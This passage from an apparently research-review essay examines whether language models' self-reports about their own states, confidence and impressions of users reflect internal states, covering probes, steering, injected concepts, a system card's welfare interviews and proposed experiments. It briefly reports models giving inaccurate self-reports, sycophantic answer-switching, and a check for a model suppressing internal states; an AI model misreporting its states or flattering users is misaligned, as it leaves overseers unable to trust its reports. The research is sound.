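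Only new experiments can show how much each of the study's other limits matters. The researchers used one wording per state and one scale, and they did not let the models reason before answering. They also ran every model in a compressed form that stores each weight in four bits, which could affect both the probes and the ratings. They acknowledge all of these limits.

The results also don't establish what happens in frontier models. Within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, and the question shifted their readings slightly less. But the link between the rating and the state before the question did not get stronger with size in either family.

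A more serious reason for caution is that an earlier study, Martorell's *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (2026), reached a much more hopeful conclusion. It also read the probes before the question, and found rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the ratings of Llama-3.2 3B. In *Don't Ask*, the corresponding links for the same model were between 0.01 and 0.06. Unlike the earlier study, *Don't Ask* removes the trend over turns when measuring the link, but that can't fully explain the difference, because without that adjustment 11 of its 32 links were significantly negative and only 7 significantly positive. *Don't Ask* deserves more weight because it has more models, more conversations and better controls. But the results of these two similar studies differ so much that an independent team should repeat the work.

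### Self-ratings and emotion probes in Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a similar comparison in a much more capable model. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. In the section on the model's possible welfare, Claude Opus 4.8 interviewed Mythos 5 about its circumstances, about 40 times for each of 41 opening questions. When a question raised something potentially negative, the interviewer asked Mythos 5 to rate its feelings from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). The average rating was 4.51, a little above neutral. The average differed by 0.85 between interviewers who led the model in a positive direction and those who led it in a negative one.

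Anthropic compared these ratings with 57 emotion probes and found modest correlations in the expected directions. The strongest was 0.40, for "refreshed", while "exasperated" correlated at −0.37. A correlation of 0.40 corresponds to 16 percent of the variance, close to the 13.6 percent in *Don't Ask*. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the 16 percent comes from the best of 57 probes and the 13.6 percent is an average over significant results.

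The more important similarity is when the researchers read the probes. Anthropic took its readings at the token where Mythos 5 began the turn containing its rating, which, as Martorell and Bianchi point out, is after the question. Anthropic chose this position because earlier work had found that emotion readings there help predict the emotions in the reply. The correlation could therefore reflect the answer the model was preparing, and it can't show that the rating describes the model's state before the interviewer asked the question.

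Taking the reading one turn earlier would help but might not be enough. By then the interviewer has spent several turns on the model's circumstances, and those turns can also change what is measured. A better control would be an interview of the same length and style about a different topic.

Another of Anthropic's results shows how easily wording can change the probe readings. Mythos 5's emotion readings were more positive when an introduction explained that the questions came from Anthropic's model welfare team than when researchers gave it the questions alone. Anthropic connects this with the approval that its models express for the welfare work, but a greeting and a polite request might have the same effect. The company warns that the probes respond to surface wording and context. An equally polite introduction from a different team would test whether the polite wording explains the change.

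Anthropic also examined the interviews in which ratings and probes disagreed most and found no clear sign that the model was suppressing internal states in its answers. This check has the same limitation, because any change the question had already made to the model's state would not show up as a disagreement.

99 percent of Mythos 5's responses included a disclaimer that it couldn't verify whether its introspection had access to its underlying states. The figure for a later Claude model was 97 percent, according to *Claude Opus 5* in the newsletter thezvi. These disclaimers are self-reports too, so they need the same checking. About 80 percent of Mythos 5's summarised opinions about its situation also included a warning that they might be products of training, up from about 20 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic doubts that the increase comes from advanced self-awareness and suggests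 that newer training data may contain more discussion of the problem.

### What this means for a question about the user

Martorell and Bianchi's questions about the user shifted the readings of probes for the model's own states by a median of 2.8 standard deviations. But they had no probe for the user's traits, so they could not test whether asking for the model's impression of the user changes that impression. The question does not change the user's message, and it might even make the relevant information easier to read.

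The question's effect on the model's internal state could explain part of the mismatch in Deas and McKeown's study. They ran their probes on messages with no question attached, but collected the model's answers after adding one. Their first-person question also restricts the model to two words, a format nearly as narrow as a single digit. However, adding a question does not always destroy the information, since Llama-3.1 8B judged warmth well when a third-person question came before the message.

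Some probes for a model's assumptions about the user may also change what they measure. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández took their readings after adding "I think the race of this user is" to the conversation. Those words could prompt an assumption the model would not have made otherwise. Comparing readings with and without the added words, at a position where the probe works in both cases, would show how much the words affect the result.

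Ratings of the model and ratings of the user also overlap. If a model describes both itself and its users as happy, its answer about the user may partly reflect the tone of the conversation. Conversations in which a miserable user receives cheerful replies, or a cheerful user receives flat ones, would help to separate the two ratings. The probes would need the same test, because Martorell and Bianchi cite evidence that emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in a text.

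The design of *Don't Ask* would work for impressions with few changes. A researcher could make three copies of a conversation and add "What is your impression of me?" to one, "Was my message long or short?" to another, and an ordinary follow-up to the third. Both questions would limit the answer to two words. A warmth probe trained to work at the start of a reply could then be applied to all three. If both questions changed the reading equally compared with the follow-up, the answer format would be the likely cause. If only the question about the user changed it, asking for an impression would be changing the impression or the way the model encodes it. The researcher should also check whether users keep the same order from warmest to coldest in every copy. If they don't, a probe reading taken before the question is not a fair standard for comparing users.

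## Whether the answer reports an earlier state or a fresh reading of the conversation

Suppose a rude complaint leads a model to encode a user as cold and to write guarded replies. Ten messages later, the user asks what the model thinks of them, and it answers "cold". Because the complaint is still in the conversation, the model could have judged it afresh when asked. On the causal account of validity, the answer would then be a good judgement of the text but not a measurement of the earlier state.

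A language model asked for its first impression of a user can reread the conversation, whereas a person asked the same about a colleague usually has to rely on memory. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that any model could receive another model's conversation history and continue as if it had taken part. A user who switches models mid-conversation can therefore get a confident answer about their earlier messages from a model that wrote none of the replies to them. That answer may be right about the user, but the new model can't base it on the internal state that shaped those replies.

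As a model writes its answer, it can still draw on its hidden states from earlier messages. Those from the early layers stay fairly close to the words, while those from around the middle layers also encode properties such as the user's warmth. The model could use this stored impression of the user, or it could work out a new one from the information about the words, which is "rereading" only in a loose sense. Both routes start from the same text, so in an ordinary conversation they will usually lead to the same answer.

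### From an accurate answer to introspective access

The case for treating an accurate answer as a report of the earlier state goes like this:

1. While it wrote its earlier replies, the model encoded the user as cold.
2. When the user asks, the model answers "cold".
3. Across many users, the answers match the encoded impressions too often for luck.
4. If the answers match the impressions too often for luck, the impressions cause the answers.
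5. So the model has introspective access to its impressions, meaning a causal route from the state to the report other than inference from the visible text.

Researchers can check the first three steps with a validated probe. The fourth is false, because the user's message can cause both the impression and the answer. The fifth wouldn't follow even if the fourth were true, because the impression might make the model's visible replies guarded, and the model might then infer from that text that it had found the user cold.

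One way to test the argument is to give another model the transcript and ask it the same question about the user. If it answers equally well, accuracy doesn't require access to the first model's hidden states, because the second model has no such access. This wouldn't prove that the first model lacks access, since it may have used its earlier impression of the user and done no better than a reader without one.

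Steering gives a more direct test. A researcher keeps the text of the conversation fixed, including the model's replies, and steers the model's impression of the user from cold to warm while the model processes the earlier messages. If the later answer changes to "warm", something other than the text carried the change. If the steering clearly changed the impression but the answer stays "cold", the answer probably came from the text.

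The steering has to stop before the question, because otherwise it may just make the word "warm" more probable. The timing matters in practice. Martorell and Bianchi found that steering Llama-3.2 3B only before the question barely changed most of its ratings of its own state.

### Two standards for introspection

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. To test this with a model's temperature setting, they asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and answered "high". They accept this as a minimal case of introspection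 because the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the answer. They reject Gemini's account of composing a poem, in which it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose a doctor takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows the patient the thermometer when they wake up. The patient can now correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but we wouldn't call this introspection because anyone could read the thermometer. Song and colleagues require privileged access, meaning that a model introspects only if its process for learning about its internal states is more reliable than any process a third party could use with no more computation. The usual human example, which *In-Context Neurofeedback*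 (2026) also uses, is that you can tell you're hungry without watching yourself eat.

Song and colleagues repeated the temperature experiment with four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, but asked for "factual" or "crazy" sentences as well as neutral ones. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were when given the same sentences.

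However, neither kind of judgement beat chance, so the task was a poor test for an advantage. The experiment shows that these models were bad at reporting their temperature, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would have an advantage on something they could report.

The next table applies both standards to the possible results of the two tests.

| Result | Causal link (Comșa and Shanahan) | Privileged access (Song and colleagues) |
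|---|---|---|
| Another model answers equally well from the transcript | Possible, but not shown | No |
| The answer follows the steered impression while the text stays fixed | Yes | Yes, compared with a reader of the transcript |
| The answer ignores the steered impression | No | No |

The middle row depends on who counts as a third party. Someone reading the transcript would still answer "cold" and miss the change, but a researcher with a trained probe could detect it by computing one weighted sum, which takes almost no extra computation once the model has run. If that researcher counts as a third party, a model could lack privileged access to exactly those impressions that are easiest to probe. Song and colleagues exclude third parties with "special knowledge of the situation", which may or may not exclude a researcher who has trained a probe.

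For an answer to measure the model's internal state, the state has to affect the answer by a route that bypasses the text of the conversation. It doesn't matter much whether the model is more accurate than every outside observer, because an answer only as good as a probe would still be useful for closed models, where outsiders can't use probes.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) requires that a model's description of its internal state come from that state and not from a fresh reading of the conversation, which it calls internality. It also requires accuracy and grounding (if the state had been different, the description would have changed). Its fourth requirement is that the model first represents that it is in the state, so that the description isn't just an impulse to say a word. A measure of impressions could omit the fourth requirement, because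 an impulse to say "warm" would still be informative if it came from the earlier impression.

### Predicting oneself better than another model does

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found the kind of advantage Song and colleagues have in mind. They asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of their response would be if a prompt asked them to continue a sentence. They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 such questions about itself and a different model on the first model's behaviour, then tested both on questions from datasets that neither had seen in training.

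| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy predicting itself (%) | Accuracy of the other model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off after about 10,000 training examples, so more data didn't help it catch up. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behaviour (35.4 percent) better than its old behaviour (21.7 percent), although this training had included no questions about itself.

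The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Before the special training, GPT-4o scored only 32.6 percent. Even trained models couldn't predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting its own sycophancy. Its predictions of whether it would switch its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" were 74.5 percent accurate, compared with 76.5 percent for GPT-4o's.

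Even a clear advantage would not show that a model had used an earlier state. Binder and colleagues suggest that their models simulate themselves by working out internally what they would write and then extracting its second character. A model could answer questions about users through a similar fresh computation. If Llama treats misspellings as a sign of incompetence and OLMo doesn't, Llama will do so both when it first reads a message and when it judges the message again later. Llama's answers would then match its earlier impressions better than OLMo's would, even if Llama didn't use those impressions to answer. Comparing models can show that an answer is specific to one model, but only an intervention on the earlier state can show whether the answer came from it.

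### Noticing a concept that isn't in the text

Lindsey added information to a model's hidden states that wasn't in the transcript. To get a direction for a concept such as "bread", he recorded the model's internal activity as it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its network, added the direction to its hidden states, and asked whether it noticed a thought and what it was about. An answer counted only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to notice the thought before mentioning the concept. The order mattered because a model that had already mentioned the concept could have inferred the injection from its own output.

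Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to answer "yes" can't explain the result.

In these trials, the injection continued while the model answered, so the model didn't need to use an earlier state. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to requiring this. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked the model about it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When he added the direction for "bread" to the hidden states before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. The text was identical in both cases, so the model must have drawn on its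 internal activity from before the word appeared. The steering test is meant to detect this pattern, although here the state was artificial and the question was about the model's own output.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) give reason to doubt that models can identify an injected concept. They tested two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected an injection in 4 to 54 percent of its coherent responses but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 percent. When it named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 percent. We would expect the wrong answers to be related to the injected concept if the models could partly read it.

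Even the evidence that models notice injected thoughts is uncertain. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to answer "yes" when asked about another model as when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands. It claimed to notice injected thoughts more often than that, so some of the effect seems real, but without these controls a researcher would have overestimated it.

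To answer a question about a user, a model has to identify its impression, and identification was the weaker ability in these experiments. A model that detected something unusual about its impression but couldn't tell whether it was warm or cold would have to guess. When the two models guessed wrong, they tended to give more positive words than the concepts the researchers had injected. "Warm" might be a similar default, but this is speculation, because the researchers didn't inject an impression of a user.

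Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection just before Qwen's response. Qwen still detected the injection about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping early made no significant difference. Some content from the earlier state can therefore reach the answer, but the researchers warn that an injection can have lasting effects on what a model writes without the model recognising it.

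*Latent Introspection* (2026) provides better evidence that content survives. It tested whether models can detect concepts injected earlier and pick the right one from a list of nine. In all 24 conditions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's picks contained between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the concept, or roughly 16 to 52 percent of the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) needed to identify nine equally likely concepts perfectly. The paper interprets this only as evidence that the injected representation persists and that later processing reads it to answer. That would be enough for a measurement of an earlier impression.

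An injected concept may not be a good stand-in for a state that a model reaches by itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that some of the parts of a model that help it detect injections also help it report signals that arise naturally. The models were trained to report such signals, and the results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without that training.

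### Which states a model can put into words

A model may also encode an impression in a form it can't report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with a theory of the human brain in which most processing is automatic and a small part is available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives posture as an example of automatic processing, since your brain constantly adjusts it in ways you couldn't describe.

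The Jacobian lens is a method for identifying the concepts that a model's internal activity is "poised to verbalize", according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). It estimates how a piece of internal activity affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes the result as a reportable part of the model's activity within a band of intermediate layers.

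If this is right, a probe and an answer can disagree even when both work properly. The probe might detect warmth in activity that affects the tone of a reply but that the model can't report. A researcher could test this by measuring how much of a warmth probe's direction lies within the reportable part. If the overlap were very small, rewording the question probably wouldn't help, and any answer would have to come from a fresh reading of the conversation.

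### Stated confidence as a parallel

When a user asks a model how sure it is of an answer it has just given, the model could work this out by looking at the question and answer again, or it could report an estimate it stored earlier. The closest study of this question is *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026). Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested both possibilities with trivia questions, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

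They concentrated on the line break immediately after the answer. At that point the model has not yet processed the request for a confidence rating, so any estimate it holds there must have formed without the request. The researchers intervened at that token in several ways:

- **Steering.** Adding a direction for high or low confidence at the line break raised or lowered the rating. Adding it at the very next token had no effect.
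- **Restoring.** The researchers replaced the input for every word of the answer with an average, which reduced the rating to the lowest category. Putting back the original hidden state at the line break partly restored it.
- **Swapping.** They took the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence case and put it into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence cases did not have this effect.
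- **Blocking.** They stopped the token where the model gives its rating from drawing on particular earlier tokens. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the line break changed about 21 percent.

The interventions at the line break also took effect in earlier layers (around 21 to 26) than those at the token where the rating begins (30 to 35). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model estimates its confidence automatically, stores the estimate just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

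The swaps are particularly convincing, because a model that reread the question and answer would have given its original rating. The blocking results are weaker evidence. The 21 percent figure comes from a very short prompt, and with a longer one, blocking the line break made no difference. Kumaran and colleagues think the information reached the rating through other tokens in the instructions. But those tokens come after the answer, so the model could also have evaluated the answer afresh at some of them. They call retrieval the dominant route in these settings but don't claim it is the only one.

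Impressions of users may not work the same way as confidence. A model has to judge its own answer continually, but it may have less use for a summary of the user's character. A question about the user may also come many turns after the relevant message, whereas the confidence request came straight after the answer. Gemma's confidence ratings varied enough to trace, but first-person answers about users barely vary, so a similar experiment would need to use the probability of "warm" instead.

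### The matching experiment for impressions of users

A researcher could adapt the swapping test by taking two messages that ask for the same help with a laptop, one friendly and one rude, and giving both the same neutral reply. The researcher would run both conversations through the model and store the hidden state at the end of each message. They would then rerun the rude conversation with its text unchanged, replace the state at the end of the rude message with the one from the friendly message, and ask the model for its impression of the user.

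If *p* is the probability of "warm", the share of the difference that passes through the stored state is:

share = (p(swapped) − p(rude)) / (p(friendly) − p(rude))

Suppose *p* is 0.30 for the rude conversation, 0.70 for the friendly one and 0.60 after the swap. The share is then (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30), or 75 percent. Swaps between two equally rude messages would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model.

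Blocking could then test the same conclusion in another way. The table shows what each account predicts. In the last two rows, the researcher has to block the question's tokens as well as the answer's, so that the question can't pass the information to the answer.

| Change | If the answer uses a stored impression | If the model judges the text afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state at the end of the message | Moves towards the other message's answer | Little change |
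| Block the words of the message | Little change | Moves towards a default answer |
| Block the end of the message | Moves towards a default answer | Little change |

We can only test whether the model draws on an impression it formed before anyone asked if the question comes after the message. Deas and McKeown's third-person version put the question first, so we can't use its answers for this test.

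The stored state also has to be the one that shaped the replies. In a copy of the conversation, the researcher could make the same swap and have the user ask for more help instead of asking for the model's impression of them. If the swap changed the stated impression but not the help, the model would be reporting a real state that did not affect how it treated the user.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model may spread its impression over many tokens, as Magistral seems to do with confidence, and a swap at one position would then miss most of it. Swapping the states of the whole message wouldn't help, because those states also contain the words, so it would amount to replacing the text. A better test would steer every token of the message along a validated warmth direction and stop before the question. This might still change some information about the words, but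 much less than a full swap would.

Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. Kumaran and colleagues traced how a model's confidence reaches its report of that confidence. Martorell and Bianchi tested steering before and after the question separately, but for reports about models' own states. Holmov and colleagues changed answers about users by writing a new user vector into the model, but they had trained that vector on the same answers. None of them tested whether an impression of a user that the model forms unprompted carries over into a later answer, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

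## When a prompted judgement can be trusted

In psychology, Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. People sometimes did not notice something that had influenced them, did not notice their own response to it, or noticed both but missed the connection. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour using general theories about what usually causes what, so an explanation can sound sensible and still be wrong.

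*Telling More Than We Can Know* was perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness research, yet nobody was running an experimental programme that continued it, according to *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006). Some critics thought that psychologists should stop asking whether people have access to their mental processes and instead ask under what conditions they do.

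Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed such conditions in 1980. They argued that a verbal report is usable data if it covers what the person is currently attending to, comes with little delay, and doesn't require an explanation. Someone doing long multiplication can report each partial result as they reach it, but may be wrong if asked afterwards why they chose that method. In a later paper, Ericsson and Simon argued that people can, under some conditions, put their thinking into words without changing its course.

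*The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) tested reports made during and after four tasks. Thinking aloud changed people's accuracy in two of the tasks, simple addition and a choice between gambles, and generally slowed them down. Reports given afterwards showed substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four. So even when a report is given during a task, it is necessary to check whether reporting changed how the task was done.

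### Which conditions carry over to a language model

The condition about explanations is easy to apply to language models. A researcher can ask a model whether a user seems warm or cold without asking why. Asking why invites a plausible story, such as when a model in *DAIQ* said it had labelled a user female because the user was planning ahead. Nisbett and Wilson's proposal also resembles Blandfort and Pawar's conclusion that models predict their own behaviour from a rough theory of AI assistants.

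Delay can make a model's report less reliable because the text added in the meantime, including the question, can displace the state being measured. Delay affects people's reports because people forget, but a model can still draw on the whole conversation and its earlier hidden states ten turns later. Asking immediately avoids the effect of the intervening turns, but not the effect of the question itself.

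Ericsson and Simon's condition about attention has no clear counterpart in language models. They used "attention" to mean the few things that a person holds in mind at once. The attention step in a language model doesn't pick out a set of contents that the model can report. The closest candidate is the reportable part of a model's activity that Gurnee and colleagues describe, but it is unclear whether that part includes the model's impressions of users.

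### Four uses and what each needs

A moderator who wants to know whether a message is hostile needs the model's answers to agree with human raters or with the facts. It doesn't matter how the model arrives at them, so rereading the message when prompted is as good as drawing on a stored impression, and may be better.

A researcher can still rank users from coldest to warmest if the model overrates everyone's warmth by the same amount. But if the model writes "warm" for 96 percent of users, nearly all of them are tied, and the researcher needs a finer measure than the word the model writes. The most damaging errors depend on something other than warmth, such as the length or dialect of the message, because they change the users' order.

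An auditor may want to know how many users a chatbot sees negatively. If the chatbot's answers lean toward yes or no, that matters a great deal for the count, although the auditor can correct for it if they know the question's error rates. Mistakes about individual users matter less, since they can cancel out in the total.

Measuring the state that shapes a model's replies requires more than any of these. The state must cause the answer by some route other than the visible text, and the question must not have produced the state that the answer describes. An answer that is accurate about the user still has to meet both conditions.

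### Correcting a count

The reported share of warm users depends on the true share, the hit rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*, as in the earlier equations. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The share of cold users is 1 minus the result of the correction.

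Suppose Llama-3.1 8B answers the first-person question with "warm" for 96 percent of an auditor's users. The rates estimated earlier from Deas and McKeown's results are 99.5 percent for *h* and 92.6 percent for *f*, so the corrected share is (0.960 − 0.926) / (0.995 − 0.926), or about 49 percent. If the reported share were 97 percent, the corrected share would be 64 percent. A one-point error in the reported share therefore changes the estimate by more than 14 points. For the third-person question, *h* is 84.6 percent and *f* is 22.8 percent, so the same error changes the estimate by only 1.6 points.

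Chance alone can produce errors of that size. With 1,000 users, about half of them warm, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 18 points for the first-person question and 5 for the third-person one. The difference is smaller than the multipliers suggest because a share close to 100 percent varies less from sample to sample.

The first-person correction is also sensitive to small errors in the rates. The figures above assume that 48.1 percent of Deas and McKeown's messages were warm. If the share were 50 percent, the gap between *h* and *f* would shrink from 6.9 points to 3.3, and each point of error in the reported share would move the estimate by 30 points. For Llama-3.2 1B, both rates are 100 percent, so the formula divides zero by zero.

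Even well-measured rates may not hold for real users. Suppose 80 percent of the auditor's users are warm, and Llama-3.1 8B calls 95 percent of the cold ones warm instead of the measured 92.6 percent. The formula would then give a warm share of 87 percent.

The meaning of the "true share" also depends on the labels used to calculate *h* and *f*. Deas and McKeown's labels are the traits they requested, so a correction based on them estimates how many users write like warm or cold characters. An auditor who wants to know how many users the model itself encodes as cold has to calculate the rates against a validated probe's readings, taken before the question.

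### A procedure for asking

Someone who only wants to judge texts, rank users or estimate a share can stop after step 6. Measuring the model's internal state takes all nine steps, two of which require access to hidden states.

1. Copy the conversation and ask the question only in the copy. This protects the original conversation but not the model's state inside the copy.

2. Ask about "the user", not "me", since the third person improved discrimination and reduced the positive skew in Deas and McKeown's models. A researcher interested in an existing impression has to put the question after the message, so it is worth checking that the improvement survives the move. Some lean can remain, in either direction.

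3. Rotate the answer options, as Holmov and colleagues do. This cancels a preference for the first option or the letter A, but not a preference for the word "warm".

4. Use several phrasings and average them. This reduces the quirks of single phrasings but not an error that they all share.

5. Record the probability of each answer instead of one sampled word, to keep the small differences that the word hides. If a model puts 90 percent of its probability on refusing, 9 percent on "warm" and 1 percent on "cold", rescaling the last two makes it look 90 percent sure of "warm", so the probability of refusing needs recording as well. A default answer that the model favours for everyone will remain.

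6. Calibrate on messages of known type. These provide *h*, *f* and the best cut-off between warm and cold. For their human raters, Deas and McKeown paired messages that differed in warmth but had the same competence trait, such as "friendly and unintelligent" and "unapproachable and unintelligent", and the same design would help here. Calibration can't correct wrong labels, or a mismatch between the test messages and real ones.

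7. Ask a neutral question with the same answer format in another copy, to see how much of any shift in a probe reading comes from the format. The control measures the disturbance without undoing it.

8. Steer the impression while the model processes the message, stop before the question, and compare the result with random directions. A change in the answer shows that the state can influence it. Because steering can push the model into states it would never reach by itself, the size of the effect in ordinary conversations remains unknown.

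9. Compare the answer with how the model treats the user in a copy without the question. A match makes the answer useful for prediction, but the wording of the message could still cause both the answer and the treatment.

The third-person wording in step 2 also changes more than the lean. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of a situation, a question about AI agents in general predicted a model's behaviour better than a question about the model itself (average correlations of 0.16 and 0.04). But the two versions also ordered the test questions differently, so Blandfort and Pawar describe the general question as an equally accurate replacement rather than a way to get the same answer without the flattery. A third-person answer about a user may likewise measure something slightly different from a first-person one.

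### Reading a steering test

Steering towards "cold" may simply make the model more likely to write the word "cold" about anything. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) controls for this kind of leakage. The researchers steered models along a pain direction and, with the steering still on, asked them about their own state. Under the same steering, they also had the models judge the emotional tone of a passage somebody else had written.

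At the lower strength, the models still answered the question and rarely named pain. At the higher strength, they often stopped answering and wrote as if they were in the injected state. They wrote the same kind of prose when asked to judge the other passage, so the comparison could barely distinguish a report of the state from its leakage into the text. If the researchers had tested only the models' reports about themselves at the higher strength, they could have mistaken that prose for introspection.

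To test a model's reports about its impression of a user, a researcher could steer the model towards "cold user" and ask it about both the user and, as a control, a stranger who wrote a neutral message. If the model calls the stranger "cold" as often as the user, the steering has changed its choice of word more than its impression. The comparison is informative only at a steering strength where the model still answers both questions sensibly.

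### Reading a check against behaviour

A weak correlation between answers and behaviour can come from noise in the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate a ceiling *c* for each test, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given that noise. They also calculate *r*, the correlation between one model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and combine the two:

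model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

If *r* is 0.60 and *c* is 0.75, the share is 1 − 0.64, so about 36 percent of the variation that researchers can measure reliably is specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar's estimates ranged from about 4 percent for which academic subjects are hard for a model to about 97 percent in tests of policy violations during longer tasks. They treat the figures as a rough ranking, since the result depends on which other models are in the comparison.

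The same calculation would be useful before testing reports about users. If models all treat the same users coldly, *r* will be close to *c*, and a model could predict its own treatment of users well without any information specific to itself. Asking a different model would then work about as well.

A model's answers still need to be checked against its behaviour, even when they are consistent. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave models personas, the models' self-reports became more consistent between conversations, but their behaviour still did not match the reports.

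### Validity scales

Clinical questionnaires such as the MMPI-3, a widely used personality test, include validity scales that flag people who answer inconsistently, exaggerate their problems or present themselves too favourably. Clinicians read these scales before they interpret the rest of the results. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts the idea to models' confidence in their own answers.

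Twenty models answered 524 questions. After each answer, a model normally chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and then whether to bet that it was correct. Cacioli calculated six indices from these choices. One is the share of wrong answers that a model keeps, and a model fails if this reaches 95 percent. Another flags models that withdraw correct answers more often than wrong ones. Four models failed, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two more received a warning.

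To test the screen, Cacioli correlated each model's decision to keep an answer with whether the answer was correct. The correlation averaged 0.18 for the 16 models that did not fail the screen and −0.20 for the four that did. The second average is misleading because DeepSeek-R1 scored −0.80 and the other three were close to zero. If reversed, R1's decisions would be the most informative in the study. The published counts for R1 cover only 248 of the 524 questions, and those for Claude Haiku 4.5 include no withdrawals, although by its index the model withdrew about half of its wrong answers. The result needs replicating, and Cacioli describes the thresholds as provisional because they come from a single run of these 20 models.

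The screen also misses some useless answers. Cacioli tested it on eight invented response patterns, and one that randomly kept 80 percent of answers passed. The indices catch a model that gives almost everyone the same answer, but they can miss a less extreme default that carries no information. Correlating the answers with known cases, as in step 6, is a better test.

For impressions of users, calling a cold user warm is the equivalent of keeping a wrong answer. Under the same 95 percent limit, Llama-3.2 1B and OLMo-2 would fail on first-person answers about warmth. Llama-3.1 8B would pass with an error rate of 93 percent, even though it distinguishes warm users from cold ones very poorly. All three models would pass on third-person answers.

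A pass therefore applies only to the combination of model and question that was tested. In Cacioli's study, 12 of the 20 models gave inconsistent results depending on whether they chose before or after answering. Training a model to reason can matter too. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 94.6 percent of its correct answers, compared with 8.6 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, which has the same architecture. The reasoning version of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model had the opposite problem, keeping 97 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 78 percent for the non-reasoning version. A researcher who switches reasoning on, or moves to a new version of a model, has to run the screen again.

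Cacioli does not claim that models that pass can introspect. A pass is some evidence that a model's answers contain information, which may be enough for ranking users but not for measuring the model's internal state.

### Training models to report more accurately

A developer could train a model to give better answers instead of correcting the ones it gives. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented people, giving a random weight to each attribute of the options. The researchers then asked each model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the model's actual choices at 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other.

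A second round of fine-tuning used examples of accurate reports for 50 of the invented people. For the other 50, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains why some simple objections fail. The preference weights were random, so the model could not guess them from common sense about what people want, and models without the first round of training did no better than chance. The researchers also collected choices and reports in separate conversations, so the model could not infer its weights from its earlier choices. But fine-tuning may have stored a fact such as "this person cares most about price", which the model retrieves without monitoring how it makes the decision.

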